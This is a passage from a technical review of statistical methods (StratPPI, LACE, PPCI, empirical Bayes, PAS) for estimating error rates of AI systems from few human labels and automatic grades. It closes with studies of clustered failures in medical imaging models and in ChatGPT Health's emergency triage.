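Because the evaluator does not know σ_k before collecting labels, Fisch and colleagues propose a heuristic based on the grader's own confidence. If the grader gives an error probability c for a prompt, the predicted variance of the human label is c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5 and close to zero when the grader is nearly certain either way. The heuristic estimates each σ_k from these variances and then applies the formula. The large-sample guarantee holds for any positive shares, even if the grader's confidence is badly calibrated, but bad calibration can make the allocation of labels across strata less efficient.

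### Tests in simulation and on labelled data

Fisch and colleagues first simulated two strata of equal size with 10,000 automatic grades. The true outcomes had the same distribution in both, and each grade equalled the outcome plus a bias and noise. When the bias and noise were the same in both strata, StratPPI performed like PPI++. When either differed, StratPPI gave much narrower intervals, and PPI++ was barely better than using human labels alone.

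For example, suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1 and the grades have no noise but are 3 units too high in one stratum and 3 units too low in the other. Within each stratum, one label is enough to measure the bias and correct the grades exactly. When the strata are pooled, the difference in bias raises the variance of the grades from 1 to 10, so they explain only a tenth of the variation in the outcomes and reduce the number of labels needed by only about a tenth. If the strata differ in noise rather than bias, optimal allocation narrows the interval further by moving labels to the noisier stratum.

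The tests on real data used three datasets with human labels, hid most of the labels, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. In each case, Fisch and colleagues formed ten strata from the grader's scores:

- Seahorse contains 2,727 machine-written summaries in several languages, and the label records whether the source document supports the whole summary.
- AttributedQA contains answers with cited documents, and the label records whether the document supports the answer.
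- Galaxy contains 16,743 images of galaxies, and the label records whether the galaxy is a spiral.

Compared with using human labels alone, PPI++ narrowed the interval by up to 10% on Seahorse, 20% on AttributedQA and 25% on Galaxy. StratPPI narrowed it by up to 20%, 30% and 35%, respectively. The confidence heuristic helped most on Galaxy.

Fisch and colleagues also report that 300 human ratings on Seahorse, with StratPPI and the heuristic, gave about as narrow an interval as 600 ratings without automatic grades. This may overstate the gain, because doubling the number of labels narrows an interval by 29%, whereas the 20% reduction they quote for Seahorse corresponds to about 470 labels. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested a related stratified estimator on the same measure of summary quality. With 300 labels and five strata, their interval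 was 16% narrower than the one from human labels alone, equivalent to about 430 labels. On one AttributedQA system it was 29% narrower, which does match the effect of doubling the labels.

Hofer and colleagues also tested stratification on an ordinary random sample that they divided into strata afterwards, so chance determined the number of labels in each stratum. Below roughly 100 to 150 labels, their five-stratum estimator gave wider intervals than the unstratified one, because each stratum's rectifier was estimated from too few labels. With 300 labels, the nominal 95% intervals reached 95% coverage for all but two variants. Those two learned the strata from the human labels with a regression tree and also searched for the best number of strata. Their coverage was only 86% to 92%, so evaluators have good reason to fix the strata before looking at any labels.

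The confidence heuristic can be less useful when the grader's confidence is poorly calibrated. In a further test, Fisch and colleagues used such a grader, a language model, to estimate how often users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, preferred one model to another. The heuristic helped with few labels, but with more labels it shifted them too aggressively and became less effective.

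### Which part of the method produces the gain

StratPPI uses the grader's scores to form strata, correct the estimate and allocate labels. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much each use contributes. They ran replays on datasets in which people had labelled every item. In a replay, a method selects some items and uses only their labels, and the researchers compare its estimate with the average over all the labels. Three of the datasets contained human preferences between model responses, and gave eight comparisons with two different graders. The rest of the data were the AttributedQA answers of 19 systems. In the main tests, the methods used labels for a quarter of each dataset.

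Their baseline uses the grader only to form strata. It divides the items into ten bins by score (or ten within each existing group, such as coding tasks), samples from each bin in proportion to its size, averages the human labels in each bin and weights each average by the bin's share of the items. On HelpSteer3, one of the preference collections, this reduced the mean squared error by 38% compared with sampling without score bins. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, the benefit disappeared.

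Adding a correction hardly improved on this baseline. Even knowing the best fixed linear correction for every bin would have reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. In the preference comparisons, a fitted linear correction reduced the error by 5.5% to 38% without score bins, but with ten bins its effect ranged from a 0.8% reduction to a 0.5% increase. Items in a narrow bin have similar scores, so the scores help little in predicting which of those items people will rate higher. Much of the gain from combining strata with PPI on such data may therefore come from stratified sampling alone.

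Using more bins can increase the error. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, ten bins in each of four task groups make 40 strata, 30 of which receive only two labels each. Five bins per group gave a lower error in this case.

Unequal allocation had much larger effects, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues allocated labels by the uncertainty that the scores implied and then averaged the human labels without a correction. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

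The largest reduction came from a system whose five lowest-scoring bins had no variation in the human labels, so moving labels out of those bins added no variance. The largest increase came from a system whose highest-scoring answers had predicted probabilities of being supported close to 1. People judged 23% of these answers unsupported, but the predicted uncertainty was so small that the bin's quota fell from 25 labels to five. The bin held 100 answers, so this cut multiplied its contribution to the variance by about six. Making the grader's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

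An evaluator could instead use part of the label budget for a pilot to estimate where outcomes vary. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of their labels for the pilot. In the results below, the final estimate weights pilot and later labels equally within each bin, and the baseline is quotas based only on the grader's scores.

| How the evaluator set the final quotas | Systems with lower error than score-only quotas | Median error relative to score-only quotas | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
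|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | – | 1.000 | 93.75–95.08% |
| Learned from the pilot | 0 of 19 | 1.096 | 75.24–91.22% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.016 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half learned, half scores only | 17 of 19 | 0.926 | 88.09–93.54% |

Learned quotas helped on 17 of 19 systems, but only after being averaged with the score-only quotas, and the resulting intervals were too narrow or off-centre. In the eight preference comparisons, the same mixture beat score-only quotas only once.

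Coverage is low because reusing the pilot labels introduces bias and because small samples give unstable variance estimates. If a pilot happens to miss the errors in a bin, the bin looks uniform and receives few further labels, so the misleading pilot keeps a large weight in the final average. Liu and colleagues tested a way of combining the labels that removes this bias. Its variance estimate was right on average, but the median estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true variance. Most intervals were therefore too narrow, and coverage was still 85% to 93%. For the company, rare failures would make both the bias and the unstable variance estimates harder to avoid.

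A more precise average for each system does not guarantee a better choice between systems. With 250 labels per system, score-based quotas lowered the error of the estimated average for most AttributedQA systems, but the probability of identifying the best system fell from 99.07% to 97.21%. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bins and a weighted average of the human labels, and adding corrections or unequal quotas only if they improve the result the evaluator needs. Their replays measured averages and rankings, not how well any of these designs estimates a small slice.

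### Why the best allocation for the average can neglect the slice

Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the overall average. The high-stakes slice has a mass of 0.01, so it contributes 0.0001 × σ²/n_k to that variance. The variance of the slice's own estimate is σ²/n_k, which is 10,000 times as large. An allocation that estimates the average precisely can therefore still leave the slice's error rate highly uncertain.

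Suppose the grader flags none of the failures in the slice, misses failures on 0.5% of ordinary prompts, and makes no false flags. The formula then divides the 500 labels as follows:

| Error rate in the high-stakes slice | Standard deviation of the residual in the slice | Labels for the slice under optimal allocation | Labels under proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 7 | 5 |
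| 10% | 0.30 | 21 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 33 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 21 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 7 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The optimal allocation depends on how much the grader's mistakes vary within a slice, not on their average size. A slice with a 99% error rate therefore gets as many labels as one with a 1% error rate, because the residual varies equally in both. For policy A, the residual has the same standard deviation in both strata, so the optimal allocation is proportional to stratum size and the slice gets five labels. If a policy always fails in the slice and the grader never flags it, the residual there is constant and the slice gets no labels, although this policy is far more dangerous than A.

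This is sensible for estimating the average, because if the residual is the same for every high-stakes prompt, one label reveals it and more labels add nothing. But the evaluator would have to know beforehand that the residual is constant. If the only labeled high-stakes output is a failure, the exact 95% lower limit on the slice's error rate is 2.5%, below the overall average of 3%. Five failures in five labels would raise that limit to 48%. Allocating no labels to the slice would also violate the theorem's assumption, since the audit would then provide no information about the grader's error there.

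In practice, the company would have to guess the standard deviations, for example from the grader's confidence. Suppose the grader gives every ordinary prompt an error probability of 1% and every high-stakes prompt 0.1%. The heuristic then allocates

$$500\times\frac{0.01\sqrt{0.001\times0.999}}{0.01\sqrt{0.001\times0.999}+0.99\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}}\approx1.6$$

labels to the slice, compared with five under proportional allocation. The company would check the slice less because the grader wrongly considers it safe.

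Whether this also makes the overall average less precise depends on the true error rate in the slice. If the policy fails on every high-stakes prompt, the residual there is constant and the average stays precise. If it fails on half of them and on 2.02% of the others, the optimal number of high-stakes labels is about 17. Labeling only two would raise the variance of the overall estimate by about 16% compared with proportional allocation. The AttributedQA system with the 71.7% increase resembled this second case, because the grader was confident on examples whose outcomes varied.

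### Strata based on the grader's scores

The experiments on real data mostly formed strata from the grader's scores, which are available for every output. This often makes the estimate of the average more precise, but it may not separate the high-stakes slice from other prompts. For example, strata based on the flags give the same results for policies A and B. Under both policies, the flagged stratum contains 2% of outputs, all of them errors, and the unflagged stratum contains the rest, with an error rate of 1.02%. Under B, the errors in the unflagged stratum are all high-stakes, but its error rate does not show this.

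Finer scores help if the grader scores high-stakes prompts differently from others, even if those scores are wrong. For example, under policy B, a grader might give high-stakes prompts an error probability of 0.1% and all others 1%. If the company forms ten equal bins, the 1,000 high-stakes conversations all fall into the lowest bin, along with 9,000 ordinary ones. The error rate in this bin is 11.8%, compared with 2.02% in every other bin. A proportional audit would find, on average, about six errors among the bin's 50 labels. The bin that the grader rated safest would have the highest error rate, which should prompt the company to look at those errors. But 11.8% still greatly understates the error rate of the high-stakes slice, because nine tenths of the bin consists of ordinary prompts.

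If the company can recognise high-stakes prompts in advance, it can make them a single stratum and divide only the ordinary prompts by score. Proportional allocation gives the high-stakes slice only five labels, so dividing it into ten score bins would leave an average of half a label in each. Even in a single stratum, five labels are too few for a useful estimate of the slice's error rate, so the company needs to set a minimum quota or weight the sampling by severity.

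## Slice-by-slice estimates tested on labelled data

A company with only five labels in its high-stakes slice can collect more labels or use one of several recent methods that supplement the five with other information. These methods estimate each slice's own error rate, adding information from automatic signals in the slice, from similar prompts or from other slices. Researchers test them by replay on fully labelled data, comparing the estimates with each slice's known error rate.

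### Using automatic signals within a slice

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose LACE (local augmented control-variate evaluation), a method for estimating how a model's accuracy varies with a chosen feature Z, such as the difficulty of a maths problem. They call the resulting curve, or set of slice rates, a profile. The evaluator has trusted labels for a random sample of items and several auxiliary signals, S, for every item. LACE defines the slices by Z alone and uses the signals only to reduce noise in the estimates.

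The method rests on centring each signal, which means subtracting the signal's average within the slice. A centred signal averages zero there, so subtracting any fixed multiple of it from the labels leaves the slice's expected rate unchanged, however biased the signal is. The estimate for slice z is

$$\hat\theta(z)=\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}(z)-\hat\beta(z)^{\top}\big[\bar S_{\text{labelled}}(z)-\bar S_{\text{all}}(z)\big]$$

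Suppose a slice has 20 labelled conversations, two of which contain errors (10%). The grader flagged one of the 20 (5%) but 8% of all conversations in the slice, so the sample has too few flagged conversations. With a coefficient β of 0.8, the estimated error rate is 10% − 0.8 × (5% − 8%) = 12.4%.

For one signal and separate slices, LACE is PPI++ applied inside each slice. LACE also handles several signals and can average in items with nearby values of Z at lower weight. It fits the coefficients separately at each value of Z, much as StratPPI gives each stratum its own weight on the grades. The best coefficients are Var(S | z)⁻¹ Cov(S, Y | z). Since a slice may have few labels, LACE adds a penalty that pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero, which moves the estimate towards the plain average of the labels.

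With the best coefficients and in large samples, the variance falls by the factor

$$\text{gain}(z)=\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)\,R^2(z)}$$

where π is the labelled fraction and R²(z) is the share of the variation in correctness within the slice that the signals explain. For 500 items, the formula gives these gains:

| R² within the slice | 50 labels (π = 0.1) | 100 labels (π = 0.2) | 200 labels (π = 0.4) |
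|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Policy A fails on 3% of prompts of every kind, and the flags explain 66% of the variation in its errors in the high-stakes slice. With five labels among 1,000 conversations, the gain is 2.9, so the five labels could give an estimate as precise as about 15 labels would alone. But the company has to estimate the coefficient from the same five labels, which contain no failures in 86% of audits. In those audits, the estimated coefficient is zero and LACE returns 0%, the same estimate as the labels alone.

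If a policy failed on half of the high-stakes prompts and none of those failures were flagged, the flag alone would give an R² of zero in that slice. The estimate would again depend on five labels. Zhang and colleagues caution that the method should not be expected to help where a judge is uninformative or adversarial within a subgroup.

### The comparison on eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of eight public benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. Three language models (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B) answered them, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers. Each answer had six signals: an average judge score, three comparisons with other models' answers, the model's stated confidence, and how much the judge's scores changed when its instructions were reworded. The profile features were difficulty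 level, school grade, number of solution steps and text length.

For each of the 24 pairs of benchmark and model, the test revealed a random 50, 100 or 200 of the 500 labels and repeated this 100 times. The score is relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of estimates from the labels alone divided by the method's mean squared error, averaged over 20 points on the profile.

| Method | Relative efficiency | Squared error compared with labels alone |
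|---|---|---|
| LACE | 5.53 | 0.18 times |
| Model predictions without a rectifier, all signals | 2.65 | 0.38 times |
| LACE with one set of coefficients for the whole profile | 1.57 | 0.64 times |
| Prediction-powered conditional inference (PPCI), adapted | 1.26 | 0.79 times |
| StratPPI, adapted | 0.79 | 1.26 times |
| Local PPI | 0.62 | 1.61 times |

A value below 1 means the method's squared error was larger than it would have been if the evaluator had ignored the automatic signals. Both bias and extra noise can lower the value, so this result alone does not show that the method is biased.

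LACE had the lowest error in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of labels. On maths problems answered by Claude Haiku 3, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) with 50 labels was 9.9 percentage points using the labels alone and 4.0 points using LACE. With 200 labels, the error using the labels alone was 4.2 points. LACE kept most of this benefit with cheaper signals: when Llama-3.1-8B replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as both the judge and one of the comparison models, relative efficiency fell to 3.82, while the cost of judging fell from about 4 cents to about a tenth of a cent per answer.

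Local PPI, which Gu and Xia proposed in 2024, applies a rectifier near each point of the profile. In this test it used the raw judge score with a fixed coefficient of 1, so it could not reduce its reliance on a poorly scaled judge as LACE and PPI++ can. The adapted StratPPI divided the profile into five intervals of equal width and interpolated between their estimates. Its relative efficiency averaged 0.79 but ranged from 0.24 to 2.04 across the 72 combinations, so it did not fail consistently. The original StratPPI estimates the overall average, so these results are not a fair test of it in that role.

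The scoring also favours LACE, because Zhang and colleagues compared every method with a smoothed profile computed from all 500 labels, and LACE uses the same smoothing. Given all the labels, LACE would match that profile exactly, but Local PPI, which fits local straight lines, and StratPPI, which uses intervals, would not.

The target also explains why LACE's measured efficiency with 200 labels, 5.43, is more than twice the formula's maximum of 2.5. The formula describes error in estimating the rate in the wider population, which includes chance variation in which 500 questions are in the benchmark. No automatic signal can remove that variation. The test measures only error in estimating the rate for these 500 questions. For separate slices, the corresponding gain is 1/(1 − R²), which has no upper limit. The difference between the two targets would hardly matter to a company that labels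 500 of 100,000 conversations.

An estimate can also have low squared error without being valid by PPI's standard. The second-best method fits a model to the labels, predicts every item's correctness and averages the predictions. It beat PPCI because its predictions were stable, but without a rectifier, any systematic error in them stays in the estimate. Its relative efficiency fell from 3.21 with 50 labels to 2.01 with 200, as expected if sampling noise shrank while bias remained.

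Averaging over the profile can hide a large error at one place. If the estimate from labels alone is off by 5 percentage points at all 20 places, and another method is off by 1 point at 19 of them and by 20 points at the last, the second method's relative efficiency is still 1.19. On the three benchmarks with ordered levels, LACE's median relative efficiency at the five places with the least data was between 4.1 and 4.8, which is some evidence against such a pattern, at least where data is sparse. But none of the features measures how harmful an error is, and a profile by difficulty or text length may not reveal low efficiency on a rare kind of harmful error. The scores also do not measure how often a confidence interval for a slice would contain its true rate.

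### How much of the gain comes from smoothing

In the main test, LACE estimated accuracy at each point partly from questions at neighbouring points. For the benchmarks with ordered levels, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test using only questions from the same level. The ranges below cover the three models, and each version is compared with an estimate from labels alone that treats neighbouring questions the same way.

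| Benchmark and feature | Smoothed, 50 labels | Same level only, 50 labels | Smoothed, 200 labels | Same level only, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, difficulty | 4.2–6.1 | 1.4–2.1 | 4.3–6.1 | 3.2–7.3 |
| ScienceQA, school grade | 5.7–6.0 | 0.3–0.7 | 5.1–5.7 | 1.5–1.7 |
| GSM8K, solution steps | 4.9–6.9 | 0.8–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 | 1.2–2.2 |

ScienceQA has 11 grades, so 50 labels leave four or five per grade on average, about as many as the company has in its high-stakes slice. With so few, the version without smoothing was worse than the labels alone for all three models, because it had to estimate six coefficients and the penalty did not fully control the noise. The result for same-level estimation applies to a company that treats high-stakes prompts as a separate slice, and it suggests using one or two signals there instead of six.

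Zhang and colleagues tried to spread the labels evenly, using proportional stratified sampling by the profile feature, the judge score or both, but this did not solve the problem of small samples either. Compared with simple random sampling, it raised the median squared error by 53% to 67% at 50 labels and lowered it by 9% to 23% at 200 labels. In large samples, proportional allocation cannot make a stratified average less precise, but this does not apply to a local estimate with a few labels in each of many strata.

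If failures are concentrated in a narrow range, smoothing spreads them over the neighbours. Suppose the company ranks 500 prompts by stakes and the policy fails on all of the top 1% and on 2.02% of the rest. The smoothing width that LACE used on the benchmarks is 0.46 standard deviations of the feature, or about 13 percentile points on this ranking. The smoothed error rate would then be:

- about 7.9% at the very top of the ranking, where the true rate is 100%
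- about 6.3% at the 95th percentile, where the true rate is 2.02%

More labels would not improve these figures, because they come from smoothing with all 500 prompts labelled. The benchmark test used this smoothed curve as the target, so a method with a perfect score would have given 6.3% at the 95th percentile. The test also evaluated profiles only between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out the top 1%.

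A narrower width blurs the failures less but leaves fewer labels near each point. Zhang and colleagues varied the width and the penalty. With 50 labels, LACE did worse than the labels alone in at least one setting for 9 of the 24 benchmark-model pairs, always at a width narrower than the standard one. At the standard width, LACE did better than the labels alone with every penalty they tried.

### An interval for the rate at one point

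Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced PPCI in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*. PPCI has an even narrower target, the average outcome at a single chosen input x₀. Unlike LACE's benchmark test, the paper's experiments examine confidence intervals.

The audit will rarely contain a prompt with exactly the features x₀, so PPCI replaces the condition "X equals x₀" with a weighted average over all prompts. The weights come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. PPCI learns them from unlabelled inputs in a way that makes the weighted average approximate the value at x₀ for any sufficiently smooth function. Applied to an error rate, the procedure is:

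1. Split the unlabelled prompts into two halves and learn a weight function w from each half.
2. In each half, compute the weighted average of the automatic grades using the weights learned from the other half.
3. Add a rectifier, the weighted average of Y − f over the audited prompts.
4. Divide by the average weight and compute a confidence interval from the variance of both parts.

Leaving out the split into halves, the estimate is

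$$\hat\theta(x_0)=\frac{\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N} w(X_u)f_u+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)(Y_i-f_i)}{\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^{N}w(X_u)}$$

With equal weights, this is plain PPI. The weights are concentrated near x₀, so only the audited prompts near it contribute much. If the weights were spread evenly over 5% of the prompts, only about 25 of 500 labels would count. Accurate grades near x₀ partly make up for this loss, as in plain PPI.

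Sui and colleagues prove that the interval has the correct coverage at a fixed point in large samples, whether or not the grader is accurate. They tested it on simulated data, census income data and data on the popularity of blog posts. They report that local methods using only labels gave intervals that reached the stated coverage but were wide, and that PPCI's intervals were substantially narrower and still reached it. They included plain PPI only as a reference. For a claim about a named kind of prompt, these tests are closer to what an evaluator needs than the LACE comparison is, but they concern incomes and blog popularity rather than rare failures.

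The impossibility theorems rule out a useful interval at a point that never recurs unless a method makes some assumption, and PPCI assumes that the error rate is smooth. Its main theory requires the true error rate to belong to the class of functions that the kernel generates, which are continuous for the standard kernels that Sui and colleagues discuss. The theory also assumes that inputs fill their range without gaps. A policy whose error rate jumps from 2% to 100% at the boundary of the high-stakes region breaks the smoothness assumption. An error rate that rises steeply but continuously may satisfy it, but the weights would then have to be very narrow to keep the bias small, so few labels would contribute to the estimate.

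The rectifier does not remove the bias from smoothing, which comes from the weights. The proof that the grader's accuracy does not matter covers only errors in f.

### Borrowing strength from other slices

Slices need not be near each other on any scale for one to inform another. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly on most topics is likely to do reasonably well on a topic with only ten test questions. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this idea through empirical Bayes, a family of methods that learn from all the slices how much to trust each one's own data. Their estimate for slice g is

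$$\hat\mu_g=\frac{A}{A+\sigma_g^2}\,(\text{the slice's own rate})+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{A+\sigma_g^2}\,(\text{a regression prediction})$$

Here σ²_g is the sampling variance of the slice's own rate. The quantity A measures how far the true rates typically lie from the predictions. The method estimates A by averaging the squared gaps between observed and predicted rates and subtracting the sampling variance. A slice with few labels has a large σ²_g, so its estimate moves, or "shrinks", towards the prediction.

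The method's regression uses a description of the topic, the model's confidence and which model gave the answers, with no automatic grader or rectifier. Fogliato and colleagues tested it with four small language models on benchmarks divided into between 40 and more than 200 subgroups, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error over subgroups was about 30% lower than with each subgroup's own rate and 20% lower than with the regression alone. The benefit came mainly from subgroups with 15 questions or fewer. On one set of BIG-bench text-generation tasks, where most subgroups were large, the squared error rose from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

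The confidence intervals were on average 20% narrower than those computed from each subgroup's data alone. Their coverage was mostly at or above 90%, compared with a stated 95%, but this is also an average over subgroups, so coverage for the high-stakes slice could be lower.

The regression's predictions matter most for a slice with few labels. Fogliato and colleagues found that these predictions differed between models but were nearly constant across tasks for any one model. A small slice's estimate therefore moves towards roughly the model's overall average, which is the wrong direction if the model performs much worse on that slice than on the others.

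For example, suppose 100 equal slices have five labels each. The policy fails on half the prompts in the high-stakes slice and on 2.02% of those in the other slices, and the regression predicts the overall average of 2.5% for every slice. With the true variances, A is 0.0023, while the sampling variance is 0.05 in the high-stakes slice and 0.004 in the others. The formula therefore gives the high-stakes slice's own data a weight of only 4%.

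| | Each slice's own rate | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for the high-stakes slice (true rate 50%) | 50% | 4.6% |
| Typical error in that slice | 22 points | 45 points |
| Mean squared error over all 100 slices | 0.0044 | 0.0026 |

The average squared error falls by about 40%, but the squared error in the high-stakes slice quadruples. The formula treats an error rate near 50% as especially unreliable because yes-or-no outcomes vary most there.

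The estimate for Policy B, which fails on every high-stakes prompt, could be more accurate. Five failures in five labels give an estimated variance of zero, so the formula would leave the slice's rate at 100%. Five identical labels are poor evidence of zero variance, though, so an evaluator might sensibly use one pooled variance for all slices. The estimate would then be about 72%, which is too low but still alarming.

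### Shrinking towards the automatic grades

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, combine this approach with PPI. Their method, PAS, first computes a PPI++ estimate within each slice. It then shrinks that estimate towards the slice's own average automatic grade, not towards the other slices:

$$\hat\theta_g^{\text{PAS}}=\frac{\omega}{\omega+\tilde\sigma_g^2}\,\hat\theta_g^{\text{PPI++}}+\frac{\tilde\sigma_g^2}{\omega+\tilde\sigma_g^2}\,\bar f_g$$

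where σ̃²_g is the variance of the PPI++ estimate. The number ω controls how strongly all the slices shrink. PAS chooses it by minimising an estimate of the average squared error over slices, which it can compute without knowing the true rates. If the automatic averages are usually close to the truth, ω is small and the grades get more weight. Li and Ignatiadis prove that as the number of slices grows, PAS does at least as well on average as either PPI++ or the automatic averages alone.

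They tested it on Amazon ratings of 200 food products, where a language model predicted each review's star rating from its text, and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups defined by redshift. They kept the labels for 20% of the items in each slice. The squared errors below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Data and grader | Labels alone | Automatic grades alone | PPI++ in each slice | PAS | Share of slices where PAS beat labels alone |
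|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general language model | 24.3 | 41.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 71% |
| Amazon, model trained on other products' reviews | 24.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 81% |
| Galaxies | 2.1 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 67% |

Most of the improvement over labels alone comes from applying PPI++ within each slice, and shrinkage helps most when the automatic grades are accurate. In about a third of the galaxy groups, the plain average of the labels was at least as close to the truth as PAS. The products had roughly 40 to 180 labels each, far more than five. Li and Ignatiadis give only point estimates and leave confidence intervals to future work.

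If the grader never flags a slice's failures, PAS shrinks that slice's estimate towards an error rate of 0%. The amount of shrinkage depends on the other slices, because they all share ω. Suppose again that the high-stakes slice has a 50% error rate and each slice has five labels, and that the grader catches two thirds of the errors in the other slices and makes no false flags. With known variances and the best ω, PAS's average estimate for the high-stakes slice would be about 41% if it were one of 100 slices. If it were one of 1,000 equal slices, it would contribute too little to the average squared error to affect the tuning much. The best ω would then be close to zero, and PAS would estimate the slice's error rate at below 0.1%.

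## Do errors cluster in practice? Observed systems and training experiments

Slice estimates based on automatic grades fail for policy B because its failures are concentrated in the high-stakes slice and the grader misses the failures there. Either problem can occur without the other. If the grader makes no false flags, the automatic average for a slice falls below the slice's true error rate by

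$$\text{error rate in the slice}\times(1-\text{grader's sensitivity in the slice})$$

This gap is large only if the policy fails often in the slice and the grader misses most of those failures. For the high-stakes slice, the possibilities are:

| What clusters in the slice | True error rate | Share of failures the grader catches | Automatic average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy's failures | 100% | two thirds | 67% | 33 points |
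| Only the grader's mistakes | 3% | none | 0% | 3 points |
| Both, as with policy B | 100% | none | 0% | 100 points |

If only the policy's failures cluster in a slice, that slice still gets by far the worst automatic grades. The estimate is wrong if only the grader's mistakes cluster there, but by no more than the slice's modest error rate. A slice where the policy always fails can look perfect only if the grader's mistakes cluster there too. Researchers have often measured clustered failures, less often clustered grading mistakes, and hardly ever the overlap between them.

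### Hidden subgroups in medical models

The best-known examples of clustered failures come from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for data in which one label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. They studied a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it ranked a random image with the condition above a random image without it 87% of the time.

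A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Four in five cases had a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients already being treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

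For hip fractures, the radiologist labelled the subgroups without first looking for patterns in the errors. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures but 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of those the model missed.

Hospital records might not have revealed either subgroup. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes slicing by recorded attributes as the standard approach in medicine and notes that it cannot detect failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that developers' records do not always correspond to the failures that matter to clinicians. Such subgroups are harder to identify than policy B's high-stakes prompts, which anyone could recognise in advance.

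Automated searches sometimes help find subgroups with high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features and compared groups with high and low error rates. Only 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method hardly separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* suggests that such searches can fail because networks learn to ignore variation irrelevant to the task, so the internal features may not record what the failing images have in common.

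Failures can also cluster by recorded attributes, as they did for defendants under 25 in the COMPAS audit. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the records of 212,140 patients to predict deaths in hospital. Its predicted risks differed from observed death rates by 0.27 percentage points overall, but by 0.65 points for Black patients and 0.63 points for patients aged 18 to 29. Only 0.69% of these young patients died, so the typical error for them was almost as large as their death rate.

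Pfohl and colleagues also tried training methods designed to improve results for the worst-off group. With few exceptions, these did no better than ordinary training on all the data, and they concluded that improving results for a subgroup may require more or better data from it. Small groups are also the hardest to evaluate. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) note that models tend to be least reliable on these groups. They found that adding synthetic test cases improved estimates for small groups in tabular data. But synthetic cases depend on what the generator learned from real ones, so they cannot replace labels from a slice where failures follow a different pattern.

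### Language models and urgent medical questions

The measured result most like policy B comes from ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written patient cases, each in 16 variants, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. Among cases with a single correct answer, its accuracy was 93.0% when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 48.4% when the patient should go to an emergency department. In 33 of the 64 responses to these emergency cases, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead.

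These failures came mostly from one scenario, a worsening asthma attack. According to the supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system recommended too little urgency in 28 of the scenario's 32 responses. Over all 960 responses, it made this error in 46, or 4.8%. The asthma scenario supplied 3.3% of the responses and 61% of the errors:

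- Asthma scenario: 28 of 32, or 87.5%
- All other scenarios: 18 of 928, or 1.9%

We can learn only a limited amount from these counts because the 64 emergency responses cover just two medical situations, asthma and a complication of diabetes. The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and found no such errors in 128 responses. Combining both sets lowers the emergency error rate from 52% to 17%. A company that treated "emergencies" as one slice would therefore still average over very different error rates.

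Another failure depended on a detail that few auditors would use to define a slice. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the service showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results.

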